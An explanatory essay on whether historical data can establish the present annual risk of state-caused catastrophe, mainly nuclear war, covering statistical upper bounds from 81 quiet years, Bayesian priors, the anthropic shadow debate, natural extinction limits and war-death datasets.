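# Can data establish how great the risk of a state-caused technological catastrophe is today?

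## What is being estimated, and what would count as an answer

State-level catastrophic risk is the chance that governments cause, or fail to prevent, a catastrophe from a powerful technology. Nuclear weapons are the oldest and best-studied example. Governments also run laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, build cyber weapons that can disable power grids, and oversee (or neglect to oversee) the companies developing advanced AI. Few people deny that the risk is real, but it is much less clear whether evidence can establish its present size, partly because people who argue about the number often mean different quantities.

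A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10 million people, unless a study sets a different threshold. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used that threshold in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* when they asked specialists about deaths from nuclear weapons, and it works just as well for a pathogen. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, distinguishes extinction from the wider category of existential risk, which also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but finds no single crisp definition of a "global catastrophic" risk. The quantity to estimate is the annual probability of a catastrophe, specifically for the present year.

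### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

A state can cause a catastrophe by going to war, by running a weapons program that goes wrong, or through an accident with something in its custody. It can also let one happen if its rules are too weak to prevent a private laboratory's mistake, or if its health service has no plan for the resulting outbreak.

A state can cause a catastrophe that it also failed to prevent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly told his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and ask Moscow for orders, as Scouras (2021) recounts in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*. No American knew that the submarines near Cuba carried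 such weapons, according to Hellman and Cerf (2021) in *An existential discussion*. If Savitsky had fired and a general war had followed, the Soviet state would have caused it, because its own officers would have used its own weapon. Both governments would also have failed to prevent it, since Moscow had left the decision to three officers who were under attack and out of contact, and Washington had attacked without finding out how the submarine was armed.

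Anyone who adds the two risks together therefore has to subtract the overlap. As an invented example, say the yearly chance that a state causes a catastrophe is 0.6% and the yearly chance that a state fails to stop one it could have stopped is 0.7%. If 0.3 percentage points of each are the same events, the total is 1.0%, not 1.3%. Failures of prevention are also harder to count than wars, which either happened or didn't. To blame a government for a pandemic, someone has to judge how many people a competent government would have saved. A pandemic that killed 12 million people under bad management might have killed 8 million under good management.

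### How many deaths

Published figures for "the risk of nuclear war" cover different events. Scouras counts any non-test detonation of a nuclear weapon anywhere in the world, because any use could draw in the major nuclear states. Other researchers ask about the risk of 10 million deaths, of a tenth of humanity dying (some 800 million people), or of extinction.

Williams and colleagues list annual rates from three earlier surveys of experts: 2.2% for a nuclear attack (2005), 0.45% for a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War (2015), and 0.11% for the loss of a tenth of humanity (2022). Different people were answering different questions in different years, so all three rates could be right, and the twentyfold gap between the highest and lowest does not show that experts disagree.

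The gap persists when the respondents are the same. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. Place and time frame matter as much as the death toll, and very different figures could each be reported as the odds of nuclear war. In *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Update October 2022* (2022), the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would use any nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%, and the chance of a nuclear strike on London in the next one to three months at about 0.02%.

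The probability of crossing a higher threshold is the probability of crossing a lower one multiplied by a conditional probability, the chance that an event which crosses the lower threshold also crosses the higher. If the chance of any nuclear use is 1% a year, and one use in ten would grow into a war that kills 10 million, the annual probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. The one in ten is hard to estimate because there are no cases of nuclear escalation to count. Scouras advises against multiplying probability by deaths. A likely but small terrorist attack and an unlikely but enormous war can have the same product yet call for different policies.

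### From one year to many

Suppose the annual probability is *p*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. What remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
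| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 55.2% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 99.98% |

The formula can also convert a total chance into an annual one, so a 20% chance over ten years is 2.2% a year, slightly more than a tenth of the total. It assumes that *p* is the same every year. Nobody believes that of a whole century, so the columns for long periods show what the total chance would be if today's *p* stayed the same.

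A remark by the physicist and Nobel laureate David Gross illustrates both the formula and the threshold problem. In March 2026 he told a conference in Erlangen that the half-life of humanity is about 35 years. His premise was that the risk of nuclear war had risen from 1% to about 2% a year, though NDTV quoted him calling the 2% "not a rigorous estimate." At 2% a year, the cumulative chance does pass one half in the thirty-fifth year, although the average wait would be 50 years. But Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* explained the remark as an even chance that the species will be extinct by then, while Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* described it as the half-life of "our civilization." The same figure has therefore been applied to war, the end of civilization and extinction.

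### Where a number could come from

For house fires or car crashes, *p* comes from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a stated set of past cases. That set is the reference class, and much of the judgment goes into choosing it. For nuclear war it might be the years since 1945, or the crises between nuclear-armed states, or all wars between great powers. Forecasters usually start from the base rate, but for nuclear war it is zero, and the risk obviously isn't, as CNN (2022) put it in a commentary on the odds. Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, borrows the scholar Francis Gavin's summary of the available data: two bombs dropped, nine states with nuclear weapons, no nuclear wars. (Gavin's zero leaves out 1945, when only one side had the bomb.)

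Analysts can learn little about today's risk even from the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed and so could not have given in to a threat to use them. Acton (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and (Sort Of) Love Nuclear Forecasting*, compares the task to predicting modern U.S. presidential elections from the results of those held before 1804, when the electoral system changed. A count of past cases gives the present rate only if the process producing them has stayed at least roughly the same over the period studied. This assumption, called stationarity, does not hold here.

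People also mean two things by probability. As a frequency, "1% a year" means that out of a great many years like this one, about one in a hundred would contain a catastrophe, but this year happens only once. As a degree of belief, "1%" means how strongly a person expects the event given what they know, which makes sense for a single year. A degree of belief has to start from a prior, which is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible answers before taking the data into account. People with different priors move toward agreement when they have plenty of data, but their estimates barely change when they have little.

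The most authoritative account of how scarce the data are is *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first part of a study by the US National Academies, ordered by Congress, of how analysts assess these dangers. The committee asked what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what time horizon. It concluded that past examples are rare and that there is "little direct evidence that can be relied on to make empirical estimates" of likelihood. It made no estimate itself, though US agencies do run their own risk models. It identified seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, from deliberate preventive attack to accident and misinformation, and warned that they interact, so their risks can't simply be assessed separately and added up. The committee also noted that expert opinion is often the only evidence available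 for some parts of the problem.

Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, extends the point to every global catastrophic risk, since none has ever destroyed modern civilization. Lowering the threshold to 10 million deaths provides some data, because both world wars and the 1918 influenza crossed it. But these data describe conventional wars and a natural virus, so one still has to argue that they are relevant to nuclear, engineered or digital catastrophes.

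### Whether to estimate at all

Some scholars think the exercise is a mistake. In October 2022, with Russia bombarding Ukrainian cities and commentators offering odds of nuclear war between 10% and 25%, Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery rejected such figures in Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*. Frequencies are useless, they argued, because the event is so rare. Degrees of belief help people adjust their own opinions but do not reveal the actual chance that Vladimir Putin will order a strike, and nobody can adjudicate between two people's numbers or combine them into one. President Kennedy put the odds during the Cuban crisis between one in three and even; McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put them at one in a hundred. (Kennedy's figure, Scouras notes, was for war and did not specify nuclear war, though Scouras thinks the one would probably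 have led to the other.)

Nelson and Montgomery also describe an upward bias in outside estimates. Leaders make threats in public and often show restraint in private, so each repeated threat raises the estimates and nothing visible lowers them. They recommend "possibilistic" thinking, which means accepting that nuclear use might happen, with a likelihood no one can determine, and working to prevent the events that could lead to it. Vinton Cerf, who argued against numerical estimates in the exchange with Martin Hellman, adds that people can twist a figure to support any conclusion they like.

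In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records gave widely different estimates of the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

One defense of such estimates is that governments act on them anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whose account the Carnegie Endowment cites, US intelligence agencies in fall 2022 estimated a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, which prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, was once skeptical of these forecasts. He changed his mind because he thinks that if officials are already guessing, they should do it explicitly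 so that others can test their assumptions. The absolute level of risk matters too. Acton argues that someone who sees a 0.01% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons over Crimea can reasonably arm Ukraine to retake it, while someone who sees a 10% chance has good reason to hesitate.

Some policies cannot be compared without numbers. Keeping missiles on high alert may deter a surprise attack better but also make an accidental launch easier. As Baum points out, both can be true, and only the relative size of the two effects determines which policy is safer. Verbal descriptions of the odds are a poor substitute for numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at 30% and told Kennedy it had "a fair chance," which he reportedly took as favorable odds. Williams and colleagues use the episode to argue for stating the number.

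This shows that estimates would be useful, but not that we can obtain them. Acton defends estimating the risk in a specific crisis with an identifiable trigger, but remains doubtful about estimating the chance of a NATO-Russian nuclear exchange at some time over the next 50 years. Nelson and Montgomery go too far in saying that nobody can adjudicate between numbers. Nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 2% a year, but we can rule out 1% a day because years have passed without such a catastrophe.

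### Three standards

Evidence could "establish" the level of risk in three senses, all weaker than a precise figure.

The easiest kind of answer to establish is an upper bound, the highest annual probability that the record does not rule out at a stated confidence level. If the risk were 1% a day, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe would be 0.99^365, or 2.6%, so one such year is enough to reject a daily risk that high at 95% confidence. This requires no theory of deterrence and no prior. But it leaves open every probability below the bound, so annual risks of one in a thousand and one in a billion are both consistent with the record.

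Estimating a risk to within a factor of ten requires a lower bound and an upper bound. Hellman tries to supply both for the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war. Ten percent is too high, because the world has survived about 60 years of nuclear deterrence, and the chance of that would have been only about 0.2% at 10% a year. Hellman thinks 0.1% is too low, because it implies that deterrence would last about a thousand years, and at the past rate that period would include about ten crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones. That leaves roughly 1% a year, or a range from 0.3% to 3%.

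Hellman's upper bound comes from the historical record, but the lower bound depends on judgment. If each of those ten great crises per thousand years had Bundy's one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to nuclear war, the risk from them would be 0.01% a year, a tenth of Hellman's lower bound. With Kennedy's odds, it would be 0.3% to 0.5% a year, well above that bound. Lesser crises would add to the risk, but nobody knows by how much. The National Academies thought the method merited further investigation and noted that it had not been widely tested.

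The last standard is the direction of change, meaning whether the risk is rising or falling, whatever its level. Nelson and Montgomery accept claims of this kind ("more than yesterday"). The National Academies suggest that comparisons of risk may serve decision makers better than absolute figures, but add that computing a comparison generally requires an absolute figure to start from. Their committee called the direction of the overall trend in nuclear risk unclear. Counting catastrophes won't reveal the trend. If the annual probability doubled tomorrow from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would fall only from 90% to 82%, so ten years without one would be consistent with either figure. Evidence of a trend has to come from more frequent events, such as false alarms, crises or the collapse of treaties, and someone has to show how much each of them changes the risk.

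## What eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe can show

The simplest evidence about nuclear risk is the number of years without a nuclear catastrophe, which had reached 81 by 2026. No nuclear war has killed 10 million people, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, because the numerator in the fraction of years with an event is zero. A long run of zeros is evidence that the event is uncommon, but an uncommon event can still happen for the first time. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes E. J. Smith, a sea captain who said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about, and who was commanding the Titanic when it sank five years later.

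### The highest risk that fits the record

Suppose the annual probability *p* has been the same throughout. The chance of 81 quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^81, which shrinks as *p* grows. To find the upper bound at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

If the risk had been above 3.6% a year, the chance of going eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe would have been less than one in 20. Concluding that there is a 95% chance the true risk is below 3.6% would require a prior, which this calculation doesn't include.

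When an event has not occurred in any observed case, doctors use the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of cases to get an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. For 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe, it gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year.

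Even this loose bound excludes some published figures. In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves (2019) considered an annual probability of 7%, the top of one published range for an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. At a constant 7%, the chance of at least one war in the 70 years after the first Soviet nuclear test would have been 99%, so Graves rejected 7% as too high for a long-run rate.

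People sometimes use the upper bound as a cautious estimate in a further calculation, but this can make a danger look less likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that upper bound gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using a best estimate of the false-positive rate, which drew on medical experts, gave a 5.3% chance.

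An officer who has to judge whether a missile warning is genuine could make a similar mistake. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm a year. If the annual chance of an attack is 0.1%, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If the officer uses the 3.6% bound to be on the safe side, the same alarm seems to have a 3.5% chance of being real, and the case for launching looks about 35 times stronger. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also cautions that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

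### Where a best estimate comes from

Anyone who wants a single best figure has to combine the record with a prior. The oldest recipe is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. It begins by treating every annual probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then weights each one by its chance of producing the record, (1 − p)^81, and takes the average:

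∫ p(1 − p)^81 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^81 dp = 1/83 ≈ 1.2%

Laplace's rule gives a probability of (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2). The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on probabilities close to 0% and 100%. It gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, which is about half of Laplace's figure. Statisticians also use a third prior, which puts practically all its weight at those two extremes and gives an estimate of zero.

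All three add something to the data here, although statisticians call them "noninformative," meaning that they are supposed to add nothing. Winkler and colleagues explain that a prior of this kind works like a set of imaginary observations. Laplace's is equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in two years before the real count began, and Jeffreys's to half a catastrophe in one year. The real record then adds 81 years and no catastrophes, so the 1 in Laplace's estimate of 1/83 comes entirely from the prior.

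| Prior, as imaginary data | Annual risk before the record | Annual risk after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 catastrophe in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 catastrophes in 1 year (Jeffreys) | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 catastrophe in 50 years | 2% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 catastrophes in 100 years | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The last two rows are invented, but they are at least as reasonable as the first two. Both standard priors start with an even chance of catastrophe in the first year, which a sensible observer in 1945 would not have expected. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe was only 1 in 82.

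In medicine, experience with similar products often provides a better starting point. Winkler and colleagues consider a new dye for medical imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk of such a reaction could be as high as 1.8%. But doctors know that the old dye caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. With a prior that reflects this experience, the best estimate is 0.022% and the upper limit falls to 0.11%. Nuclear deterrence has no predecessor with a known failure rate, so the prior has to come from arguments about how wars start, and people disagree about those.

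### How little the quiet years discriminate

How far the record should change anyone's mind depends on how much the chance of 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe differs between levels of risk. Statisticians call this chance the likelihood.

| Annual risk | Likelihood of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 3.6% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but it is almost useless for distinguishing between risks of 1% and below. It is only 2.2 times as likely at an annual risk of 0.01% as at 1%, although those risks differ a hundredfold. A single coin toss that lands heads is almost as informative about whether the coin is two-headed or fair, since heads is twice as likely with a two-headed coin. Steward similarly finds the record consistent with one nuclear war every 100 years on average.

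People whose initial estimates of the risk differ widely will therefore still differ widely today. In 1945, one person might have given a 90% chance to an annual risk of 1% and a 10% chance to an annual risk of 0.01%, while another might have swapped those probabilities. Their average estimates would have begun at 0.90% and 0.11%. After 81 years without a catastrophe, those estimates should have fallen to 0.80% and 0.06%. The first was about eight times the second in 1945 and is now 14 times as large.

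Waiting for more data would lower the upper bound too slowly to be useful. One more year without a catastrophe lowers it from 3.63% to 3.59%. Excluding an annual risk of 1% at 95% confidence would take 298 such years in total, and excluding 0.1% would take about 3,000, or until roughly the year 4940.

A single catastrophe, however, would raise the estimates a great deal. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. It had made so few flights that one crash took it from statistically the safest plane in the world to the most dangerous. A nuclear catastrophe in 2027 would double Laplace's estimate, from 1.2% to 2.4%. Hellman responds to the shortage of data by also studying close calls, since a year in which war nearly broke out is different evidence from a calm one.

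### Which event, which start date, which unit

The figure of 3.6% depends on several choices, including which event to count. If the event is any use of a nuclear weapon in war, the record includes 1945. One year with such a use out of 82 calendar years gives a 95% range of about 0.03% to 6.6% a year, so there is now a lower bound as well. There is a good case for leaving out 1945, because Japan's position then had little in common with that of a country facing a nuclear-armed enemy today. But the lower bound depends entirely on that one year, and without it the data can't rule out any rate below the upper bound.

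The calculation gives 3.6% whether the threshold is 10 million deaths, a billion deaths or human extinction, because no nuclear war has reached any of them. Extinction must be less likely than 10 million deaths, but a count of zero doesn't show how the risk falls as the death toll rises.

The start date matters less, as long as it stays within the early Cold War. Only one country had the bomb before the first Soviet test in 1949. Counting from that test gives 77 years without a catastrophe and a bound of 3.8%. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which by 2026 gives 71 years and a bound of 4.1%. Someone who thinks only recent decades resemble the present would start much later, which would raise the bound considerably.

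The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. If the risk varies, the upper bound can still hold as a limit on the average risk over the period, but not on the risk in any one year. For example, the record would look the same if the risk had been zero every year until now and were 50% in 2027.

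The choice of unit, such as years or crises, changes the answer most. Nuclear wars may grow out of crises, with little risk in calm years. Graves counts two crises as serious enough to matter, Cuba in 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Two crises without a war rule out only a risk above 78% per crisis. Graves also estimates how often such crises come. One came in the 57 years between Cuba and 2019, when he wrote, which gives an average gap of 57 years. The same method gives 64 years by 2026. He had to rely on judgment for the chance that a crisis leads to war, and he chose a range of 30% to 60%.

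One can also count the years that pairs of nuclear-armed rivals have existed. The six main pairs are the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; China with Russia and India; and India with Pakistan. If each rivalry starts with the later country's first nuclear test, the six add up to 301 years. If every pair is equally dangerous, the upper bound on the risk is 1.0% per pair per year. Only one of these pairs existed before 1964, but all six exist now, so the bound for today's world is 5.8% a year, well above the 3.6% from counting calendar years.

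Adding pairs that were never likely to fight lowers the bound. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs with close to 1,600 pair-years among them, which gives a bound of about 0.2% per pair. Most of that apparent precision comes from pairs such as Britain and France, whose long peace is no evidence about the risk of war between India and Pakistan.

Steward makes this criticism of a well-known statistical study by the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus. Rauchhaus calculated, with 95% confidence, that two states without nuclear weapons are between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war as two states that have them. Steward objects that many of the pairs in the data were irrelevant, and that the method failed because it was used to estimate the probability of an event that never appears in the data. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller later redid the analysis with a technique suited to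 that problem, and Steward reports that the size of the deterrent effect in their results is highly uncertain.

### The anthropic shadow

So far, the years without a nuclear catastrophe have counted as ordinary evidence. A well-known objection is that nobody could look back on a nuclear war that had killed everyone. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them.

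*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the standard version, which builds on a model from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, occurs in a given stretch of the past, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. The 2010 paper's example uses P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1.

Now picture 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and wipes out the inhabitants of 450. That leaves 550 planets where anyone can study the past, and only 50 of those have a catastrophe in their history. The survivors see a frequency of 1 in 11 when the true chance was 1 in 2. In symbols, the chance of finding a catastrophe in one's own past is

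PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this quantity gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. Here it is 5.5, which they take to mean that the true probability is 5.5 times the historical estimate. As Q approaches zero, the parameter grows without limit. They conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of an event that would certainly cause extinction. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could discover because nobody would have survived them.

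Ćirković and colleagues applied the argument to a dispute about particle accelerators. Physicists had argued that high-energy collisions could not destroy the planet because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) by working from the ages of planets.

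*Anthropic Shadow* is mainly about natural hazards, and its authors thought deep history could reveal little about human-made ones. Others have extended the idea to the Cold War. In the popular version, our survival proves nothing, because even if humanity had destroyed itself in 99% of possible worlds, we would still find ourselves in one of the others. akarlin (2025), in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applies the argument to international politics, and one commenter on the post compared it to believing in magic under a new name.

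### Why survival still counts as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the fullest reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had other evidence. The mistake is to look only at what survivors see and forget how surprising it would be for anyone to survive if the danger were high.

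A numerical example shows the mistake. Suppose geologists find traces of two supereruptions in 22 periods of history, a frequency of 1 in 11, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We can then compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period, 1 in 11 and 1 in 2.

Humanity gets through all 22 periods 15% of the time if the chance is 1 in 11, but only about twice in a million tries if it is 1 in 2. Survival alone therefore favors the lower figure by about 79,000 to 1. Given survival, finding exactly two eruptions favors the higher figure by about 15 to 1, because survivors of a dangerous history will have seen unusually few eruptions. This second effect is real, and it is the one *Anthropic Shadow* describes. Together, the evidence favors 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1.

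The result holds whatever numbers are chosen. The chance of seeing *k* eruptions in *n* periods and surviving them all is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) Q^k. The survival factor Q^k is the same for every value of *p*, so it does not affect how they compare. The other factors are the same as for a biased coin, so the best-supported value of *p* is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*. Thomas calls the contrary argument a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

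Ordinary survivorship bias is a real problem, but this case is different. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, since the researcher would have found ten centenarians anyway. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence.

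To settle which of these cases humanity's position resembles, Thomas introduces Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. Jill sees that Earth has gone a long time without a fatal eruption and reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. Their knowledge differs only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill," and neither fact has any bearing on volcanoes. Jack can therefore reasonably draw the same conclusion.

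Part of this depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, which philosophers dispute. Two rules dominate the debate. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if chance had first picked one possible world and then picked them at random from the people in it. The self-indication assumption gives worlds with more people proportionally more weight from the start. The two rules give different answers to many puzzles, so one might expect the anthropic shadow to depend on which is right.

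In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor found that surviving the Cold War is evidence that the risk of extinction was low. In Taylor's example, the chance that a cold war ends in extinction is either 99% or 10%, and the two are equally likely at the outset. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Someone alive afterward can rule out every world that ended. Survival had a 1% chance if the risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low, so the odds are now 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. The self-sampling assumption starts with a 50% probability of high risk, and the self-indication assumption starts with 43.6% because dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average. Both end at 1.1% because every remaining world has the same population, two billion.

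Self-indication and self-sampling can again disagree slightly if there are other inhabited planets. In the discussion below Rose (2024), a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the commenter Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets that face the same risk of catastrophe, which is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After surviving, an observer puts the probability of the higher risk at 35.7% using self-indication and 38.5% using self-sampling, both well below the initial 50%.

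The strongest form of the shadow argument requires an observer to stay at 50%. That would take a different rule, such as one that first fixes the period of history and only then selects a world in which someone is alive at that time. Another commenter in the thread, trammell, knew of nobody who defends such a rule. Thomas's own treatment also relies on the contestable premise that people should match their expectations to known chances in the ordinary way even when those chances affect how many people will exist. On balance, the replies are much stronger than the original argument. Survival is evidence of safety, with the same limits as any other short run of years without a catastrophe.

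### How deadly an event would have to be

The dispute hardly matters for most nuclear catastrophes, because they would leave billions of witnesses. In the original model, Q is the chance that humanity survives, which is practically 100% for a war that kills 10 million people. The assumption most favorable to the shadow argument is that Q is instead the chance that any given person survives. With a world population of 8 billion and P still at 0.5, the overconfidence parameter then has the following values.

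| Share of humanity killed | Q | Overconfidence parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% (10 million people) | 0.99875 | 1.0006 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 500 |

Even someone who fully accepts the shadow argument should therefore raise the upper bound for a war that kills 10 million only from 3.631% to 3.635%. For a war that kills half of humanity, the correction is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of prior. The correction is large only for a war that kills almost everyone. For extinction from nuclear war, someone who accepts the argument would have no upper bound, while someone persuaded by Thomas would keep 3.6%.

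Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a related point. Nuclear wars usually leave survivors who rebuild, so if such wars were frequent, most people would be living after one and would find its remains. We find none, which is evidence against a high rate of such wars.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity has a far longer record of surviving natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to set an upper limit on the extinction risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so the researchers consider higher rates almost certainly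 ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, which gives a lower but less certain limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

They also tested whether a selection effect could have biased the result. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, any scientist will find a long history behind them. In most versions of their model, this loosened the limits by less than a factor of two, because if extinction were frequent, the few species that did develop science would mostly have done so early, and their scientists would find a short history. The limits broke down only when they assumed that science could hardly ever arrive early. They found this implausible, partly because signs of modern human behavior appear in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and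 western Asia. Thomas thinks no correction is needed even then, because surviving long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

Other evidence is consistent with the limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that mammal species typically go extinct at a rate of fewer than two per million species-years, and that *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

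This long record offers no reassurance about nuclear weapons, because the calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 0.04% of the 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this point themselves and give an example of how far a new danger could exceed the natural ones. If Kennedy's odds for the Cuban crisis were right, and only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

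The limit also covers only extinction, a far higher threshold than 10 million deaths. The 1918 influenza killed more than 10 million people without bringing humanity anywhere near extinction. A species can suffer many catastrophes and still survive for 200,000 years.

Modern conditions have added to some old dangers. Air travel can now spread a natural disease, and a government could mistake a small asteroid for an attack and start a war. The long record still helps a little in judging these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural causes together used to be. Under the tightest limit, the factor is 870.

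Humans have survived for 200,000 years, so the method that gave 3.6% for nuclear war gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 a year for extinction from natural causes. For a new technology, the count of years without a catastrophe can start only when the technology appears. Genetic engineering dates from 1973, and 53 years without an engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people give an annual bound of 5.5%. For advanced AI, a count that starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 covers only four years and gives a bound of 53%.

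## What the record of wars implies about very large ones

At least three wars of the past two centuries probably killed 10 million people or more each: the Taiping rebellion in China and the two World Wars. Researchers therefore have actual cases of very large wars to study. If small and large wars follow a common pattern, researchers can also use the many small ones to estimate how often to expect an enormous one.

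### What the datasets count

Most of the research uses the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, from 1823 to the early 2000s. The list counts only military deaths, which are easier to establish than civilian ones, so it leaves out massacres, famine and disease. The difference can be large. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) points out that historians commonly put the Taiping rebellion's total toll at about 20 million, while the project records only about 111,000 battle deaths. That figure comes from the project's separate file on civil wars and covers only the rebellion's second phase.

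The list also leaves out whole wars. Before the League of Nations existed, a war qualified only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel report in *After the Hemoclysm* that the list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They prefer Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. It includes wars with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the two sides were states.

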